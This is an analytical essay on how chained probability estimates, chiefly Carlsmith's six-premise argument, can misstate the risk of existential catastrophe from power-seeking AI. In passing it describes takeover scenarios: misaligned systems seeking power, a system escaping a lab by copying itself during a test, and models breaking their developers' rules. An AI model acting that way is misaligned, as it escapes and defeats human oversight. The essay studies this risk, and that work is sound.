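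Carlsmith's estimates show that he conditioned premise 3 on the premise about incentives. His 40% for premise 3 assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, while the 35% in his shorter version doesn't. Since he gives strong incentives a probability of 80%, these figures imply a probability of only 15% for premise 3 without them, so he treated the two premises as strongly linked. He also writes that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true, but he doesn't say how likely he thought it was before that update.

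Premise 5 looks more vulnerable. By then misaligned systems have done over a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith says things are looking dire. He still puts the chance that the problem grows into the disempowerment of humanity at only 40%, because he expects disasters to provoke a response. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. The damage would be evidence that the systems are dangerous, but it would also push people to act against them. Proper conditioning has to include both effects, so it won't always raise the later figures.

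### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Many people would rather give a range for a step than a single figure. Being unsure of a step's probability doesn't by itself make the whole chain more or less likely. If X and Y are the uncertain probabilities of two steps, and the steps are independent once X and Y are known, the chance that both steps happen is the mean of X × Y, and

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

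The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, and zero if they are independent. Suppose each is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. If they are independent, the four equally likely products are 81%, 27%, 27% and 9%, and their mean is 36%, the same as 60% × 60%. If X and Y are always equal, the product is equally likely to be 81% or 9%, and its mean is 45%. The correct figure for the first two sub-steps in the table above is 45%, because the difficulty of alignment made both probabilities high or both low.

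Independent uncertainty does change the spread of the products. With three independent steps of this sort, half of the eight combinations have a product of about 8% or less, but the mean is still 21.6% because one combination comes to 73% and three come to 24%.

This lopsided spread is the basis of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which a health economist writing as Froolow entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that regularly discuss AI risk. Respondents assumed that someone would build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities, and gave conditional probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average probabilities for the six steps multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

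He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by computer. For each forecast, the computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and his headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure depends on how he summarised the forecasts. He used the geometric mean of their odds, which is found by multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back into a probability. A few tiny values pull this average far down. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is about 9.6%, six times as high.

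The ordinary mean is the right one for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it wins, and its chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. On average it pays $25, so its chance of winning is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and someone who sold many such tickets at $9 would lose a lot of money. Froolow's results have the same problem. About 5% of his forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If we read the forecasts as possible worlds, as he does, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the risk, which is more than 1.6%.

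Froolow borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. It suits that question better because the expected number of civilisations can be enormous while the most likely number is zero, so a large average doesn't make it surprising that we see none. But Froolow was averaging probabilities, and the average of several equally credible probabilities is itself the overall probability.

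He cares less about the 1.6% than about the spread. He argues that if the world is either quite safe or very dangerous, a policy designed for a middling risk suits neither case, and finding out which world we are in would be very useful. That advice is sensible if the spread describes the world, but his survey can't show that it does. One respondent might say 50% because they think the outcome depends on a future event as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another might give the same answer because they think alignment is already either almost sure to work or almost sure to fail, and they don't know which. Only the second has a reason to try to find out whether our world is the safe one or the dangerous one.

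Even 9.6% is probably too low as a summary of the respondents' beliefs, because the computer mixed different people's answers. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of three steps and an optimist gives 30% to each, their own products are 72.9% and 2.7%, with a mean of 37.8%. If a computer picks each answer at random from one or the other, the mean product falls to 21.6%. In the survey, the mean product was about 17.3% when Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, so mixing different people's answers had removed almost half of the estimated risk. A small part of the difference may come from questions that some people skipped.

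Froolow acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gives the example of reaching AGI by copying a human brain in software, which would affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to align. He doesn't think the objection is fatal, partly because the correlation had less effect on his preferred average, which rose only from 1.6% to 2.3% when he kept the answers together. But that average was sensitive to other choices, and leaving out the most extreme answers raised it to about 7%.

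### A force behind the early steps

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that anyone who imagines the early steps coming true should become much more confident about the later ones, for two reasons. First, if one or two surprising steps on a list happen, some underlying force is probably driving the rest as well. Second, the future usually goes in a direction that nobody predicted. If it follows the first steps that somebody wrote down in advance, the reasoning behind the list was probably at least partly right, so the doubt that kept the later estimates modest should shrink.

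Carlsmith agrees with the second reason and suggests that the force might be very fast or concentrated growth in AI abilities, civilisation's general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. But the main facts in the argument seem to him largely separate: how hard alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. The best link he can find is through people's beliefs. If the early steps come true, the pessimists' view of the world becomes more credible, and that view also predicts the later steps.

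This kind of link can have a large effect. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to Soares's six probabilities being right and an 80% chance to Carlsmith's. If the reader averages their figures for each premise using those weights and multiplies the averages, the total is 10%. But Soares gave the premises higher probabilities, so each one that comes true is evidence for his figures. The reader should give his figures a 48% chance after three premises and 57% after four. The probability of premise 5 is then about 72%, compared with 51% under the original weights. Soares's six probabilities multiply to 69% and Carlsmith's to 5.1%, so the correct total is 0.2 × 69% + 0.8 × 5.1%, or about 18%.

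So even if Carlsmith is right that the facts are separate, an estimator who treats the premises as separate can still be badly wrong. Whether this happens depends on how much credence the estimator gives the pessimists at the start. Soares's figures put the risk at 69%, so Carlsmith's total of 5.1% allows at most a 7.4% chance that they are right, even assuming there is no risk if they are wrong. An estimator who accepts Carlsmith's total but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Soares is right has contradictory beliefs. Carlsmith proposed a two-step version of the argument that would expose this contradiction. The first step is that AGI arrives by 2070, and the second is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how likely disaster is once it does.

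How a premise comes true also matters. Soares doesn't expect AI to do trillions of dollars of damage and leave humanity in charge, because he thinks few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but too weak to take control. If it happened anyway, premise 4 would be true, but part of Soares's view would have failed. A reader who had moved towards his view after the first three premises would then have a reason to move back.

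### Correlated answers from the report's reviewers

In 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong looked for links of this kind in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its premises. The writer converted the probabilities to log odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises. More correlations were positive than chance would readily explain. Reviewers who gave a high probability to premise 3, that alignment is hard, also tended to give a high probability to premise 5, that power-seeking grows until humanity loses control. The writer suggested that both answers reflect a general belief that things change in sudden jumps. Premises 2 and 4 were also positively correlated, perhaps because some reviewers believe more strongly that society gives way to incentives.

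The writer told readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. There were only about a dozen sets of figures, and the significance test treated the correlations as independent, although they all came from the same few people. The writer also left out one reviewer and had to adapt Soares's figures to the six-premise form.

A much larger sample wouldn't settle the matter, because correlation between people's answers is different from dependence within one person's beliefs. The pessimist who says 90% to everything and the optimist who says 30% give perfectly correlated answers. But if each is sure of their own view and treats the steps as separate tosses of a weighted coin, each has multiplied correctly given those beliefs. If everyone in a group says 60%, 60% and 60%, their answers show no correlation, but if they all believe in the common cause from the first example, they have all made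 the same mistake.

Correlated answers show that people's general outlook affects their estimates for several premises at once. That matters to an estimator who isn't sure which outlook is right, for the reason we saw in the mixture of Soares and Carlsmith. But we can't tell from the correlation whether a given reviewer had already allowed for this doubt in their conditional probabilities.

The forum writer thought failing to make this allowance was the biggest part of the fallacy, and compared it to trading shares. Someone who loses money betting against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday should hesitate to bet against it on Thursday, even if they have no idea what they got wrong. Similarly, people usually estimate these chains because somebody else thinks the outcome is likely. Each step that comes true is evidence that the other person understands something, so the estimator should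 defer to them more, even without seeing why they were right. The writer expected people to find this very hard to do when they are only imagining that the earlier steps came true.

A theorem gives the argument a formal version. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, in such a way that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. Suppose some fairly simple procedure produces a sequence of statements S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, all consistent with the reasoner's axioms. Then the probability

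P(Sₙ | S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

approaches 1 as n grows. The reasoner comes to trust the procedure even if the statements have no logical connection with each other.

The theorem is about the long run, but Carlsmith's chain has only six premises. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula, gives a rough idea of how much we can learn from a short run. Suppose we know nothing about a source's reliability and treat every level from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that its first claim is true is 1/2. If each claim turns out to be true, the chance rises to 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. The chance that all six are true is the product, 1/7, or about 14%. Someone who gave every claim 50% would get 1/64, or about 1.6%, the figure Soares warned about.

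A person who starts out completely unsure can reach 14% or 1.6%, depending on whether they update on each step they imagine being true. But Laplace's rule treats the premises as similar claims from one source, with no other evidence about any of them. Premise 1 is a forecast about engineering and premise 6 is a judgement about what would make the future bad, so the truth of the first is little evidence for the last. For the AI argument, the right amount of updating is probably somewhere between what Laplace's rule gives and none at all.

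### Premises 1 and 2 in 2026

Carlsmith published his figures in 2021, so readers can now check the early premises against what has happened since. If premise 1 is true, his other five figures give a risk of 7.9%. If premises 1 and 2 are both true, the remaining four give a risk of 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

This doubling wouldn't mean he was wrong in 2021. He gave premises 1 and 2 a 52% chance of both being true, and 52% of 9.9% is 5.1%. Anyone who held his figures should have expected either to end up at about 10% or to learn that premise 1 or 2 was false.

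Premise 2 looks close to settled. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI. Their companies have spent billions of dollars on it and plan to spend hundreds of billions or even trillions more. The premise itself is about incentives to build APS systems, and Carlsmith uses that word broadly. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables. So nobody has to want a system that understands power, as long as the useful systems turn out to understand it. A doubter could still assign a 5 or 10% chance to some other design doing the work better by the time APS systems are feasible.

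Premise 1 takes more judgement, because an APS system needs three properties. The first is outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power. In February 2026, *The simple case* listed chess, Go, StarCraft and weather forecasting among the things AI did better than any human, and none of these brings much power. The list soon looked out of date, as AI systems have since produced original research, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of such a task. Companies also sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which covers much of the second property, agentic planning. The third, strategic awareness, is the hardest to confirm, because a model may be able to explain how power works without using that knowledge in its own plans.

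According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. That is compatible with premise 1, which doesn't require a system that could take over the world. Premise 1 also allows until 2070, so with 44 years left it is reasonable to treat it as almost certain even if no existing system fully qualifies. The exact figures make little difference to the total, which is 8.9% if the first two premises are each given 95% and 9.9% if both are certain.

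But the early date should affect the later premises. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 had to cover worlds where APS systems arrive in the 2060s as well as the 2020s. One of his reasons for hope was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems come within a decade of his report, most of that time is gone. Soares also said that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Someone who crosses out premises 1 and 2 and keeps the other four figures is therefore conditioning on the premises having come true, but not on how soon they did.

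The behaviour of present models is less clear evidence about premise 3. Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. But systems that couldn't take control would probably leave humanity in charge whether or not alignment is hard, so this is weak evidence for either side. Cases in which models break their developers' rules are more informative. They suggest that good behaviour is hard to guarantee and, if companies release the models anyway, that faulty systems can still look attractive to deploy. Most rule-breaking isn't an attempt to gain power, though, and a company may tolerate faults in a weak system that it would not accept in a dangerous one.

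This can change the total considerably. Suppose a reader thinks the behaviour seen so far is twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. They should raise the premise's probability from 40% to 57%, which raises the total, with premises 1 and 2 granted, from 9.9% to 14%. If they think the behaviour is twice as likely if the premise is false, premise 3 falls to 25% and the total to 6%. They might also have to revise their probabilities for premises 4 and 5, since a reader who has become more worried about alignment may also have become more inclined to trust the people who worried about it first.

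In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his estimate to above 10%. His original figures give less than that even if premises 1 and 2 are treated as certain, so he must have raised at least one of the figures for premises 3 to 6, unless the difference came from scenarios outside the six premises.

In November 2025, when Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than he thought was typical at Anthropic. He thought it was fairly easy to write a rule against taking over the world, but harder to build AI systems that follow their rules at all. He put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in the double digits.

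He didn't divide that estimate into premises or tie it to 2070, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the early premises coming true. Once premises 1 and 2 are granted, his later figures would barely have to change to give a total just over 10%. To reach 20% through premise 3 alone, he would have to raise its probability from 40% to about 81%.

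## Catastrophe by routes the chain leaves out

Even if every figure in a chain is properly conditioned, the product is only the probability that all the steps come true. Carlsmith accepts that estimates based on his premises are lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe before 2070 without all six being true.

The probability that all six premises are true is a lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe, but Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate of that bound isn't necessarily cautious. If he set it too high, the real risk could be below 5.1%.

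### The missing term

Let X be an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and let A be the claim that all six premises are true. Then

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The six premises together imply X, so the first term is P(A), or 5.1%. Anyone who gives 5.1% as the whole risk is treating the second term, P(not A) × P(X|not A), as zero.

The formula also works for the misalignment premise alone. Suppose premises 1 and 2 are true. Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of 40%, and if it is true, his remaining figures give a 24.7% chance of catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is still 5% if premise 3 is false. The risk is then

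0.4 × 24.7% + 0.6 × 5% = 9.9% + 3% = 12.9%.

Multiplying by the 52% chance that premises 1 and 2 are true gives 6.7%, compared with 5.1% from the chain. The total would be 5.4% if the illustrative 5% were 1%, and 8.3% if it were 10%.

This correction matters most to people who are optimistic about alignment. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* gave premise 3 only 15% and put the overall risk at 0.4%. His other answers imply a probability of about 24% that the first two premises are both true, and so about 20% that they are true and premise 3 is false. A 1% risk of catastrophe in that case would add 0.2 percentage points to his total, raising it by half. The same 1% would raise Carlsmith's total by only about 6%.

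The earlier split of premise 3 leaves a similar gap. Suppose someone gives 60% to 3a (that alignment is hard in absolute terms) and gets 40% by multiplying 3a and 3b. If premise 3 has a 10% chance of being true when 3a is false, that adds 4 percentage points, so the probability of premise 3 should be 44%. This raises the overall risk from 5.1% to 5.7%.

### Where a missed route can lie

Carlsmith's figures also show how much probability remains for other routes to catastrophe. The table groups possible futures by the first premise that is false.

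| First premise to fail | Probability | Could power-seeking AI still cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35% | Yes, if other kinds of AI system seek power |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 13% | Yes, if someone builds them anyway or other systems seek power |
| 3. The misalignment premise | 31.2% | Yes, through accident or carelessness |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 7.3% | Only if humanity loses power without much damage |
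| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 8.1% | No |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.3% | No |
| None | 5.1% | This is the outcome the chain counts |

In the forum discussion of his draft, Carlsmith said that almost any catastrophe of this kind would make premises 4 to 6 true, and that premise 1 doesn't require much. He thought premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false in a world where the catastrophe happens anyway.

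An accident could cause a catastrophe even if premise 3 is false. Premise 3 would be false if testing exposed nearly every dangerous system, because misaligned systems that look attractive would then be hard to build. But a system that nobody wants to release might still get out, for instance by copying itself from a laboratory's computers during a test. Carlsmith gives unintentional deployment as an example of a route the chain misses. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that his total leaves out some such scenarios, and a summary of his later reply names unintentional deployment as the main one.

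Accidents add to the total probability only where the chain hasn't already counted them. If misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy are easy to build and one escapes by accident, premise 3 is true and the later premises can account for the damage. So someone who thinks a tenth of all catastrophes would begin with an accident shouldn't add a tenth to the product.

People could also botch alignment even if it is fairly easy, a case Carlsmith suggested to Soares. Premise 3 requires aligned systems to be *much* harder to build. One commenter on the six premises imagined that they need only a little extra computing power, and that companies that use it gradually lose their market to companies that don't. Premise 3 would then be false, but careless companies could still deploy dangerous systems. Carlsmith discusses the same pressure at a later stage of his argument, where he says that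 the extra resources needed for safe methods put cautious developers at a disadvantage and could stop society from correcting the problem.

Third, someone might build APS systems despite weak incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith's three-premise version has no premise about incentives, so it already covers this case. Of the 35% he assigns to its misalignment premise, 32 points come from worlds with strong incentives (80% × 40%) and 3 from worlds without them. He explains that weak incentives make it harder for a misaligned system to look attractive. Those 3 points add about 0.4 points to the overall risk.

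Removing a requirement can't make an outcome less probable, so the three-premise version should give at least 5.1%, but it gives 4.6%. To be consistent, Carlsmith would have had to assign the last of the three premises about 23% instead of 20%. That is a small discrepancy for someone who gives every figure to the nearest five points, but it is larger than the contribution from weak incentives, so his figures are too coarse to measure that contribution.

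Systems that don't qualify as APS might also seek power. For example, a system no better than a good human professional at any important task could still be dangerous if thousands of copies worked together. The reviewer with the 0.4% total raised the related possibility that serious misalignment might come from how people connect many models rather than from the training of any one of them. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the LessWrong post that looked for correlations between reviewers' answers, makes an exception of premise 3 for a similar reason. Its author, aront, can imagine humanity losing control to a large network of AI systems that are each aligned.

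The chain leaves out such a network unless the network as a whole counts as an APS system. Carlsmith allows that a collection of specialised systems might together make up an APS system, in which case premise 3 applies to the collection. The reviewer was more hopeful about worlds in which power-seeking comes only from the interaction of many systems, partly because keeping humans involved would probably help more there, and Carlsmith agreed.

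AI systems could also disempower humans without causing the damage that premise 4 requires. The same reviewer found it hard to picture a trillion dollars of damage without knowing what form it would take, and said he would rather skip the premise and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. In his reply, published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith granted that AI systems might "outgrow" human institutions without damaging anything, by running a successful economy of their own and expanding into space much faster than humans. He would count this as disempowerment if it deprived people of resources and opportunities they would otherwise have had, but not if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished.

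The chain does cover a sudden takeover without any earlier disaster. The takeover itself would do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so premises 4 and 5 would come true together.

### How much the other routes add

We can also ask how often all six premises would be true if the catastrophe happened. Since P(X and A) = P(X) × P(A|X), and the premises together guarantee X,

P(X) = P(A) / P(A|X).

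If catastrophes in which all six premises are true account for 90% of the total probability of catastrophe, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1% to 5.7%. If they account for only half, it rises to 10.3%.

In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, aront expects this share to be high in most disputes of this kind, because a takeover by AI systems usually implies that people could build them, had reasons to, and failed to make them safe. aront therefore thinks missed routes are only a fairly small part of the fallacy.

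Carlsmith's own adjustment is consistent with this. His extra percentage point or two implies that all six premises are true in about 72–84% of the catastrophes he has in mind. He set looser limits in the forum discussion, where he didn't see the routes through premises 2 and 3 as more than about half of the risk and hadn't heard of scenarios outside the premises that could plausibly account for more than two-thirds of it. He asked critics who disagreed to name their scenarios and say how likely they were.

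Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the power-seeking report, gave its six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He predicted a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it fitted the premises.

| | Product of the premises | Total with other routes | Share of the total in which all the premises are true |
|---|---|---|---|
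| Carlsmith (2021 figures) | 5.1% | about 6–7% | about 72–84% |
| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | 75–86% |
| Soares (three premises) | 77% | higher, but not stated | at least 77% |

Carlsmith and Lifland attribute about the same share of the risk to routes the chain covers, although the product of Lifland's estimates is almost six times as large as Carlsmith's. The routes the chain leaves out therefore can't explain much of their disagreement. Lifland gives the misalignment premise 75% and Carlsmith gives it 40%, and that difference alone nearly doubles the product.

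Soares has even less room to add. He gives APS systems an 85% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, so unless other kinds of system cause the catastrophe, his total can't go above 85%, and missed routes could add only about 8 points to his 77%. Doubling Carlsmith's total to allow for missed routes would still leave it far below Soares's.

### Misuse is a different question

Lifland's extra 5–10 points may not all come from missed routes, because "any" AI catastrophe covers more than misaligned systems taking power. For example, a dictator might use perfectly obedient AI systems to rule permanently. Carlsmith leaves such cases out even when he adds his percentage point or two. He also leaves out catastrophes from kinds of misalignment that don't involve seeking power.

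Critics sometimes mix omitted routes to a takeover by misaligned AI with catastrophes that don't require misalignment. The commenter who described careful companies losing their market also listed cases where alignment is easy but the outcome is still terrible, including an AI-assisted dictatorship and a society that aligns its AI successfully and then permanently commits itself to bad values. Someone replied that these aren't failures of alignment, because they can happen even when alignment succeeds. If the question is how likely misaligned AI is to take power, the market example corrects Carlsmith's estimate, while the dictatorship and the bad values belong to a wider question about AI.

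The total existential risk from AI still matters, especially for deciding how much effort to put into reducing it. Another commenter on Carlsmith's draft pointed out that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving part of it into another category, which might falsely reassure readers. He asked Carlsmith to also publish an estimate for all AI-related existential risk. That estimate would help readers who are worried about every kind of AI catastrophe, but it wouldn't show that 5% was too low for the kind Carlsmith was estimating.

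### The dispute over the 80%

The premise about incentives came up again in 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. Yudkowsky asked how the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. He cited Carlsmith's 5% as one example, calling it a multiple-stage fallacy estimate that gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

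Another commenter replied that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% is the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems, if such systems are feasible. People can try to build something even if they lack strong incentives to, and a system can be agentic without being APS. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The same commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the power-seeking report commits the fallacy, and had thought so when the report came out. The commenter argued that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems, so the premise isn't necessary for a takeover. Correcting Yudkowsky's description of the premise doesn't answer this objection.

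A third commenter thought even 90% was too low for the premise and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year count as a strong incentive. The commenter who had given the 90% figure had a much larger incentive in mind, and meant incentives at the time APS systems become feasible. By then, other AI systems might already have made human intellectual labour obsolete, and strong incentives to build APS systems might come only long afterwards. On further thought, this commenter moved closer to 95%.

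The two complaints call for different corrections. If 80% is too low, raising it to 95% brings Carlsmith's total to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% brings the total to 6.4%. If takeover doesn't need the premise, the 80% can stay, but the estimator has to add the risk from the 13% of futures in which APS systems are feasible and the incentives are weak. If these futures were as dangerous as those with strong incentives, where Carlsmith's figures give a 9.9% risk, they would add 1.3 points and bring the total to 6.4% again. If their risk were 25%, they would add about 3.3 points, for a total of 8.4%.

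Making both corrections in full would count the same futures twice, because raising the premise to 100% leaves no futures with weak incentives. Either way, Carlsmith's total stays below 10% unless futures with weak incentives are far more dangerous than those with strong incentives.

### Adding up too many routes

Estimators can also make the opposite error. If several routes lead to the same outcome and no two of them can happen together, the probability of the outcome is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each route and lists enough of them will get a total that is much too high. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed calling this a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that people seldom do the sum, and instead just call the case for an outcome disjunctive and leave readers to overestimate the total.

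The habit of giving answers too close to 50% makes this error worse. In the earlier model, a person with this habit reports 10.8% for a route with a true probability of 1%. For five such routes that are mutually exclusive, the reported probabilities add up to 54%, while the true total is 5%.

These routes can also overlap. Weak incentives, accidental release and power-seeking by systems that aren't APS could all be part of the same catastrophe, so someone who gives each of them 3% and adds 9 percentage points counts every shared case two or three times. The table of futures prevents this by listing each future only once, under the first premise that fails.

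The formula P(X) = P(A) / P(A|X) gives another check. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 5.1%, thinks of five other routes, and adds 5 points for each. The total is about 30%, which is also what Lifland got from the six premises alone. These figures imply that if power-seeking AI did cause a catastrophe, there would be only a 17% chance that all six premises were true. In most such catastrophes, APS systems would have been infeasible, the incentives to build them would have been weak, safe systems would not have been much harder to build, or humanity would have lost power without great damage. Someone who finds that hard to believe should lower the figures for the extra routes or raise the figures for the premises.

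## Writing survival as the chain

Carlsmith, Soares and Lifland all multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. But according to Arbital, the multiple-stage fallacy can make almost any proposition seem unlikely, and that includes "humanity survives". Someone who lists everything survival requires, gives each requirement a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities will conclude that humanity probably won't survive.

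The earlier model of middling answers, in which a person reports 0.8p + 0.1 when their evidence supports p, shows how much one person's estimate can differ between the two approaches. Suppose their evidence supports 40% for the misalignment premise, and so 60% for its denial. They can split the premise evenly into sub-steps that must all be true for it to be true, or split the denial evenly into requirements that must all be met for the premise to be false.

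| Number of parts | Probability of premise 3 after splitting the premise | Probability of premise 3 after splitting its denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 37% | 48% |
| 4 | 29% | 58% |
| 8 | 19% | 73% |

With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, 19% gives an overall risk of 2.5% and 73% gives 9.3%. The person has the same evidence and the same habit throughout the table.

### The same argument in positive words

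Carlsmith's appendix includes positively worded versions of his argument, which describe how humanity avoids the catastrophe. Soares replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this doesn't meet his objection at all. The reason is De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic:

not (A₁ and A₂ and … and A₆) = (not A₁) or (not A₂) or … or (not A₆).

If catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, then one false premise is enough for survival. Anyone who gives a 5.1% probability to all six being true therefore has to give 94.9% to at least one being false.

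The habit of giving middling answers also affects the reworded argument. It pushes the estimate for a conjunction of n steps towards 1 in 2^n, so it pushes the estimate for the matching disjunction towards 1 minus that, which is 87.5% for three steps and about 98% for six. In the model, the person reports 0.8p + 0.1 for a claim and 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1 for its denial, and these always add up to 100%. Rewording every premise therefore gives the same total, with the same error.

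Carlsmith answered that he had meant the positive version mainly to address a different bias. Some people think it is virtuous to be sceptical, so they give a low probability to whatever claim they are reading. Such a person might give 40% to "aligned systems are much harder to build" and 40% to "aligned systems are not much harder to build". Comparing the two versions would show that these probabilities add up to 80% when they should add up to 100%.

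Positive wording can also make missed routes easier to notice. It makes explicit the assumption that humanity is safe if, for example, the incentives to build APS systems are weak, so a reader who overlooked that assumption in the original chain might now object to it.

### Soares's chain for survival

Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival is the conjunctive outcome. In his example, humanity needs three things to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then

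0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%,

which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says these aren't his own numbers, and he offers them only to show what such an argument feels like.

This chain differs in substance from Carlsmith's, because humanity dies if any one thing goes wrong rather than escaping if any one thing goes right. Soares fears that Carlsmith's 5% depends on his decision to treat catastrophe as the outcome that requires every step to happen.

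Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, which clearly shouldn't get 100%. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. If we grant that the three conditions together would be enough, then

P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × P(survival | at least one condition is missing).

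The chain treats humanity's chance of surviving when a condition is missing as zero. If that chance is 10%, the overall chance of survival rises to 30%, and if it is 30%, the overall chance rises to 46%. Someone who accepted the three figures would have to put it at 93% to get the risk down to Carlsmith's 5.1%.

It also matters how many conditions are missing. If the three are independent, there is a 45% chance that exactly one is missing, a 27.5% chance that two are, and a 5% chance that all three are. Suppose someone gives humanity an even chance of survival with one missing, a 10% chance with two missing, and no chance with all three missing. This person thinks every condition matters a great deal, but their overall probability of survival is still 48%, more than double what the chain gives.

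Survival doesn't need all three if nobody can build APS systems before 2070. Humanity then avoids this catastrophe however hard alignment is and however careless the researchers are. Soares gives that a 15% chance, and Carlsmith gives it 35%. If we apply the 22.5% only to futures in which the systems do become feasible, the chance of survival rises to 34% using Soares's estimate and 50% using Carlsmith's.

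Carlsmith was also unsure what "the probability that you need all three" would mean. He already gave survival a substantial probability in worlds without all three, and he doesn't like assigning probabilities to his own probabilities. The formula avoids this difficulty by using the probability of survival when at least one of the three is missing.

Soares thought the real test was to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival. Suppose one person gives a 5.1% chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true and a 22.5% chance that all three conditions are met. Humanity either suffers the catastrophe or avoids it, so the probabilities of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%, but these two figures add up to 27.6%. The other 72.4% covers futures that neither chain describes, in which at least one premise is false and at least one condition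 is missing. For example, alignment might be hard and the research culture poor, but an early accident might frighten governments into banning the most dangerous systems.

Carlsmith's total of 6–7% implies that humanity survives nearly all of those futures. Someone who thinks it survives few of them will get an estimate near Soares's 77%. Neither chain gives a reason to choose one view over the other, so anyone deciding between them has to estimate the risk in those futures directly.

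Carlsmith found the idea of comparing the two accounts helpful, but thought the right approach depends on the argument. According to a summary of Soares's reply, Soares thought that in this argument survival is the outcome that really requires several things. He thought that writing survival as a disjunction inflates its estimated probability unless the estimator is very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's figures.

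### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland made a related criticism in his review of the power-seeking report. Players of strategy board games often think about win conditions, meaning positions from which they would feel fairly sure of winning. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach such a position with AI. He thought asking only how to avoid catastrophe biases their risk estimates downwards.

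In his ultimate winning position, aligned APS systems are well established and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned one that ruins things. He also described a possible halfway position, in which the main developers agree to slow down, and aligned AI systems that fall short of APS watch for dangerous systems and help with alignment research.

His main reason was the number of developers. He thought Carlsmith's premises prompt a reader to ask whether some particular system or group of systems would disempower humanity, when lasting safety requires that nobody deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 95% chance of never deploying one, the chance that none of them ever did would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. Lifland concluded that very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

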